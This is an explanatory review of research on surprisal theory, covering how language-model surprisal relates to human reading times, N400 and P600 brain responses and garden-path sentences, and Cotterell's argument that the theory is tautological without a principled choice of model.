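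Surprisal also has a small effect on reading times in ordinary text. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, collected self-paced reading times from 2,000 people. On simple filler sentences, each extra bit of GPT-2 surprisal added about 1.1 milliseconds to the reading time of a word and another 1.1 to that of the next word. Word length, frequency and position already explained much of the variation between these words, and adding surprisal did not substantially improve the predictions. A correlation between surprisal and reading time in ordinary text supports the theory, but such text rarely contains sentences for which rival theories make different predictions.

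### Better predictors, worse fit

For years, language models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. That trend reversed in studies from around 2022 onwards. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2023), Oh and Schuler compared 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used self-paced reading times from 181 people who read stories, and eye movements from 10 people who read newspaper editorials. In all three families and on both datasets, surprisal from the smallest model improved reading-time predictions most, and the improvement shrank with each larger model.

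Oh and Schuler then looked for the words responsible. The larger models gave especially low surprisals to names, other nouns and adjectives. After "Elvis", for example, a large model can easily predict "Presley", but people take longer to read names than common nouns. On such words, the average surprisals of the smallest and largest models typically differed by more than 2 bits. Because a larger model's surprisals are lower overall, the regression assigns more milliseconds to each bit. It then overestimates reading times on words like "would" and "might", which all the models predict about equally well.

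In 2025, the maintainers of one of the two datasets announced that its original release had misaligned the self-paced reading times by one word. *surprisal is Not a Theory* asks what researchers were measuring if surprisal fitted the wrong word so well. Spillover may be part of the answer, since effects in self-paced reading often appear a word late. The eye-tracking data come from a separate source and show the same trend, so the error is unlikely to explain it.

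*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* argues that large models now predict text too well to stand in for readers. It gives two reasons:

- **Long-term memory.** Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion words, about 150,000 times as many as an English-speaking child has met by the age of 12. Such a model can complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", which many readers could not.
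- **Short-term memory.** A transformer keeps an undecayed record of every earlier word in its context. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", people slow down at "ate" because they struggle to recover its subject, and model surprisal does not predict the slowdown accurately.

Several results fit this account. Surprisals match reading times better when researchers train models on less text or weaken the models' access to earlier words. Training models on some text from biology and physics textbooks also improves predictions of how people with expertise in those subjects read, but training on too much of it makes the predictions worse.

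The article proposes limiting training data to what a person might encounter, removing facts that most readers don't know, and using networks that have to compress the context. It also suggests a training objective that gives partial credit for near misses, such as another city in place of Tupelo. But it describes the existing evidence as preliminary and mostly correlational. A direct test would be to ask readers which facts they know and then time them reading sentences that contain those facts.

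### One number and two brain responses

Reading time is a single measure of effort, but brain recordings can separate several responses to the same word. The N400 is a negative voltage shift about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, and the P600 is a positive shift that starts around 600 milliseconds. *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation* (Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues, 2025) compared both with surprisals from three German models, using data from three earlier experiments with 26 to 40 participants each.

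In one experiment, each item put the same critical word after three different openings. One item continued with "Before long, he opened the menu", and the table uses it to illustrate the average results:

| Opening | N400 at "menu" | P600 at "menu" |
|---|---|---|
| John entered the restaurant. | Baseline | Baseline |
| John left the restaurant. | No difference | Larger |
| John entered the apartment. | Larger | Larger, after correction for overlap with the N400 |

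Mentioning a restaurant makes people think of menus, even when John has just left it. The N400 is sensitive to that association, while the P600 reflects whether the event makes sense. The first two openings produce the same N400 but different P600s, so a single surprisal value for "menu" after each opening cannot match both columns.

The smallest model (176 million parameters) had nearly the same average surprisal across items after the first two kinds of opening. That matches the N400, but only because the model barely distinguished the two situations. The largest model (13 billion parameters) correctly gave the critical word a lower probability after the second kind, so it predicted an N400 difference that did not occur. None of the models reproduced the P600 pattern adequately.

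The other experiments gave mixed results. The two larger models roughly captured an N400 pattern that depended on both association and expectation. In the third experiment, a story mentioned a tourist several times, and a later sentence had someone dismiss, weigh or sign the tourist. The P600 was smallest for "dismiss", larger for "weigh" and largest for "sign". Surprisal was higher for the two odd versions than for the normal one, but it did not properly separate the two odd versions from each other.

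Yet surprisal was a statistically significant predictor of average voltage in almost every comparison, even though it often predicted the wrong differences between conditions. Reporting only the significance would have hidden those errors. Krieger and colleagues suggest that the P600 may be the better index of a reader's true surprisal, because association doesn't affect it. If so, the largest model matches the N400 poorly partly because it has a better grasp of events.

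### How hard are garden-path sentences?

Garden-path experiments on models usually test whether surprisal rises at the word that exposes the misreading. Huang and colleagues asked whether it rises enough to explain how much people slow down. They wrote 24 matched sets of garden-path sentences, and between 220 and 440 people read each item. Each participant saw only four sentences of any one type, to keep them from getting used to it.

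| Sentence | Comparison | Human slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl who was fed the lamb remained … | 202 ms |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | When the girl attacked, the lamb remained … | 150 ms |
| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl found that the lamb remained … | 64 ms |
| Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working | Whenever the nurse calls, the doctor stops … | 57 ms |

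The figures are averages for the word after "remained" or "stops", where these effects were largest.

The researchers estimated the rate a from the filler sentences and applied it to the critical ones to get each model's predictions. They used GPT-2 small and the Wikipedia LSTM from the earlier grammar experiments. For "The girl fed the lamb remained", GPT-2 predicted a slowdown of 7 milliseconds, and the human slowdown was about 28 times as large. People slowed down about 10 times as much as predicted for the "found" sentences and 7 times as much for agreement errors. The models also predicted similar effects for all three garden-path types, although the human effects clearly differed in size. Within each type, surprisal explained at most about half of the explainable variation between items.

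At 1.1 milliseconds per bit, a delay of 202 milliseconds caused entirely by "remained" would require about 180 extra bits of surprisal. The misleading opening would have to make "remained" 2¹⁸⁰ times less probable, a factor with 55 digits. Readers' expectations are unlikely to differ by that much, so either the rate isn't constant or something other than predictability adds to the delay.

Huang and colleagues consider the two explanations the theory leaves open, that human expectations differ from a model's or that predictability matters less than the theory assumes. In the second case, reanalysis probably also contributes to the difficulty. Readers may keep only one or a few analyses in mind and have to rebuild one they had dropped when those fail, whereas a language model could in principle keep all of them. The comprehension questions suggest that this rebuilding is difficult, since people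 answered correctly only 44% of the time on questions such as whether the girl fed the lamb.

### Training a model to slow down like a reader

Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) pursued the first explanation in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*. They asked whether any neural model could produce surprisals that match human garden-path effects, and tried to make one by training GPT-2 further on the reading times collected by Huang and colleagues.

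At each training step, a regression converted the model's surprisals into predicted reading times, and the program adjusted the model to reduce the squared error. In preliminary runs, training produced a shortcut in which the model lowered surprisal on ordinary words, which raised the regression's milliseconds per bit and so inflated the predictions at the critical words. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for moving the regression's coefficients away from their starting values.

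They tested each model on sentence pairs left out of its training, and repeated this 23 times with different pairs. The training sentences shared neither the critical words nor the verbs that create the ambiguity with the test pairs. For the word after the disambiguating word, the table gives the share of the human slowdown that GPT-2 small predicted.

| Type | Before training | Trained on all three types | Trained on that type only |
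|---|---|---|---|
| "fed the lamb remained" | 7% | 73% | 67% |
| "found the lamb remained" | 19% | 83% | 73% |
| "attacked the lamb remained" | 15% | 73% | 54% |

The trained model also ranked the three sentence types in the same order of difficulty as human readers did. Training on the "fed" sentences alone raised the predicted slowdown from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds for the "found" sentences and from 18.1 to 48.9 milliseconds for the "attacked" ones. So the model had learned something more general than a list of difficult words or a single construction.

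After the training, surprisals from all three sizes of GPT-2 predicted reading times better on three collections of natural text, but the models became worse at predicting text. For GPT-2 small, average surprisal on one collection rose from about 5.7 to 6.3 bits per token.

If this method could make a model match any reading data, its success would be weak evidence about predictability. Yoshida and colleagues therefore tested it on an effect that many psycholinguists attribute to memory. People read "attacked" more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator". Surprisal theory normally predicts the opposite at the verb, because "the senator" makes a verb more likely. Memory-based theories explain the slowdown as the difficulty of retrieving "the reporter" from further back. After training, the best model, GPT-2 large, reproduced only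 22% of the human effect, and the fit to natural reading got worse in most cases.

The failure suggests the method produces some patterns more easily than others. The test isn't a perfectly matched control, because the researchers left out the surprisals of preceding words, which they had included for the garden-path sentences. Too little data is a less likely explanation, since training on a single garden-path type worked much better with a similar number of pairs. The researchers leave open whether more varied data would remove the limit.

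These results show that existing models' failure to explain garden-path effects doesn't mean surprisal can't explain them. They don't show that readers share the trained model's expectations. The final test also estimated a new rate from the trained model's surprisals on filler sentences, so part of the improvement could come from a higher rate rather than from more surprisal at "remained". Yoshida and colleagues worry that surprisal theory could become impossible to refute in practice if researchers may train a model in any way they like.

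### Does some model fit every pattern of difficulty?

Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that this problem is already present in the theory's logic. For any pattern of difficulty d, one can construct a language model q whose surprisals match it:

q(w | C) = 2^(−d(w | C)) / Z(C), where Z(C) = Σ 2^(−d(w′ | C)) over all possible next words w′

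Taking the negative logarithm gives S(w | C) = d(w | C) + log₂ Z(C). Surprisal therefore differs from difficulty only by log₂ Z(C), which is the same for every word in that context.

To see this at work, imagine a language in which only three words can follow "The cat chased the". Suppose readers find "mouse" the hardest and "of" the easiest, the reverse of what anyone would expect. The difficulty values are invented:

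| Next word | Difficulty | 2^(−difficulty) | Probability | Surprisal | Difficulty − surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| of | 1 | 0.500 | 0.571 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| dog | 2 | 0.250 | 0.286 | 1.81 | 0.19 |
| mouse | 3 | 0.125 | 0.143 | 2.81 | 0.19 |

The third column adds up to Z = 0.875, and dividing each entry by Z gives probabilities that add up to 1. The surprisals fit the absurd pattern perfectly, with a rate of 1 and a baseline of 0.19. A theory that allows any language model therefore rules nothing out. The construction's one technical condition is that the model gives no probability to sentences that never end. This holds if ending a sentence doesn't become ever harder as the sentence gets longer.

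But the baseline can change with the context. If all three words became one unit harder, Z would halve, the probabilities and surprisals would stay the same, and the baseline would rise to 1.19. This matters for garden-path experiments, which compare the same word in two contexts. Cotterell treats a context-dependent baseline as the natural form of the theory, arguing that the control variables in a regression absorb it. But the regression used by Huang and colleagues did not fit a separate baseline for each context, so a model built this way might still fail their test.

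Requiring a fixed baseline doesn't remove the problem, because experimenters usually measure only one word in each context. Suppose "remained" has a difficulty of 3 after a clear opening and 8 after a misleading one. With a rate of 1 and a baseline of 0, a model that gives the word probabilities of 1/8 and 1/256 fits exactly, and the rest of the probability can go to words that nobody measured. To rule out every possible model, an experiment would have to fix the rate and baseline in advance and measure several words in the same context. If the probabilities needed to fit the measured difficulties added up to more than 1, no language model could match the data.

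### What should fix the choice of model?

Cotterell compares surprisal theory with the phrase "survival of the fittest". If fitness just means having more offspring, the phrase is true by definition. Philosophers of biology made it testable by defining fitness as a tendency to reproduce that depends on an organism's body and environment, which biologists can study without counting its offspring. Surprisal theory likewise needs a reason for choosing a particular language model that is independent of the reading times the theory is supposed to explain.

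Cotterell thinks researchers long had such a reason without stating it. They assumed that the right model was the one closest to the distribution that produced the training text. This assumption implied that better models of text should predict reading better, but the results on model size contradict that prediction. Someone defending the assumption could reply that web text is the wrong text to train on and that conversation might work better, a possibility Cotterell leaves open.

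The proposed solution is to derive the model from independently established facts about readers, such as the limits of working memory. Cotterell discusses several attempts. In lossy-context surprisal, which Richard Futrell and colleagues proposed in 2020, the reader predicts from an imperfect memory of the context. Michael Hahn and colleagues developed a version in 2022 that selects which words to keep to minimise expected surprisal with a fixed amount of memory. Three experiments on nested relative clauses supported its predictions, but the probabilities still came from GPT-2, which was not derived from such facts. William Timkey and Tal Linzen built the memory limit into the network, using a single attention head that can retrieve little at a time.

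Adding a memory limit won't necessarily help surprisal account for the difficulty of garden-path sentences. Huang and colleagues expect lossy-context surprisal to predict even smaller effects, because a reader who misremembers "When the girl attacked the lamb" as having a comma after "attacked" would find "remained" less surprising. Dropping possible parses, rather than forgetting words, would more obviously make a garden path harder, but a model that does this also needs an account of how readers recover the parses they dropped.

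*surprisal is Not a Theory* objects to the common practice of treating language models as interchangeable sources of surprisal, or testing dozens and keeping whichever fits best. The paper compared GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa models of similar size by converting the hidden states at each layer into predictions of the next word. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia correlated at 0.92 on words that people had supplied in a cloze test. But in the early layers, Pythia's top predictions were mostly strings of symbols, while many of GPT-2's were already common words. The paper concludes that choosing a model commits a researcher to a particular account of how prediction works, even if the researcher's theory is meant to be neutral about that.

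Cotterell replies that this argument would count against any measurement of an abstract theory, since every measurement involves some specific procedure. The paper anticipates this objection and answers that the problem is black-box models. Cotterell finds no definition of "black box" in it that includes transformers but excludes probabilistic grammars, and doubts that anyone can give one. The charge of tautology, by contrast, concerns only the probabilities, regardless of how a system computes them.

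Cotterell seems right about the test of surprisal theory itself. Two models with identical probabilities would predict identical reading times, whatever happened in their layers. Their internal differences become relevant when a researcher wants to explain how people form their expectations. Even with a correlation of 0.92, the models can still differ on the particular sentences an experiment depends on. Both papers argue that researchers should justify their model before they see how well it fits, but they differ on how to respond to a poor fit. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* regards making models more human-like as another form of data-fitting, while Cotterell would accept a memory limit based on independent evidence.

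### What human reading can show about a model

Readers in Huang and colleagues' data slowed down by 57 milliseconds after an agreement error but by 202 milliseconds after a garden-path sentence, which is grammatical. Reading time is therefore a poor measure of grammaticality, even for people who know the language. A model whose surprisal predicts these slowdowns poorly may still have learned the grammar.

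A model's fit to human reading times can also improve while its grammatical knowledge declines. When Yoshida and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on garden-path reading times, it predicted human reading better, but its accuracy on BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge, fell slightly, from 82% to 80%. A mismatch between surprisal and reading times could come from the model's knowledge of facts, its memory for the context, or the conversion from bits to milliseconds.

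A close match is just as limited as evidence about mechanism. The German model that matched people's equal N400s in items like the "menu" one barely distinguished the likely event from the unlikely one, whereas people's P600s show that they noticed the difference. To make a stronger case for a shared mechanism, researchers would start with a specific proposal, such as a limit on how many analyses a reader can keep. They would build that limit into a model using evidence from other tasks, predict reading times for new constructions, and check that the predictions fail without the limit.
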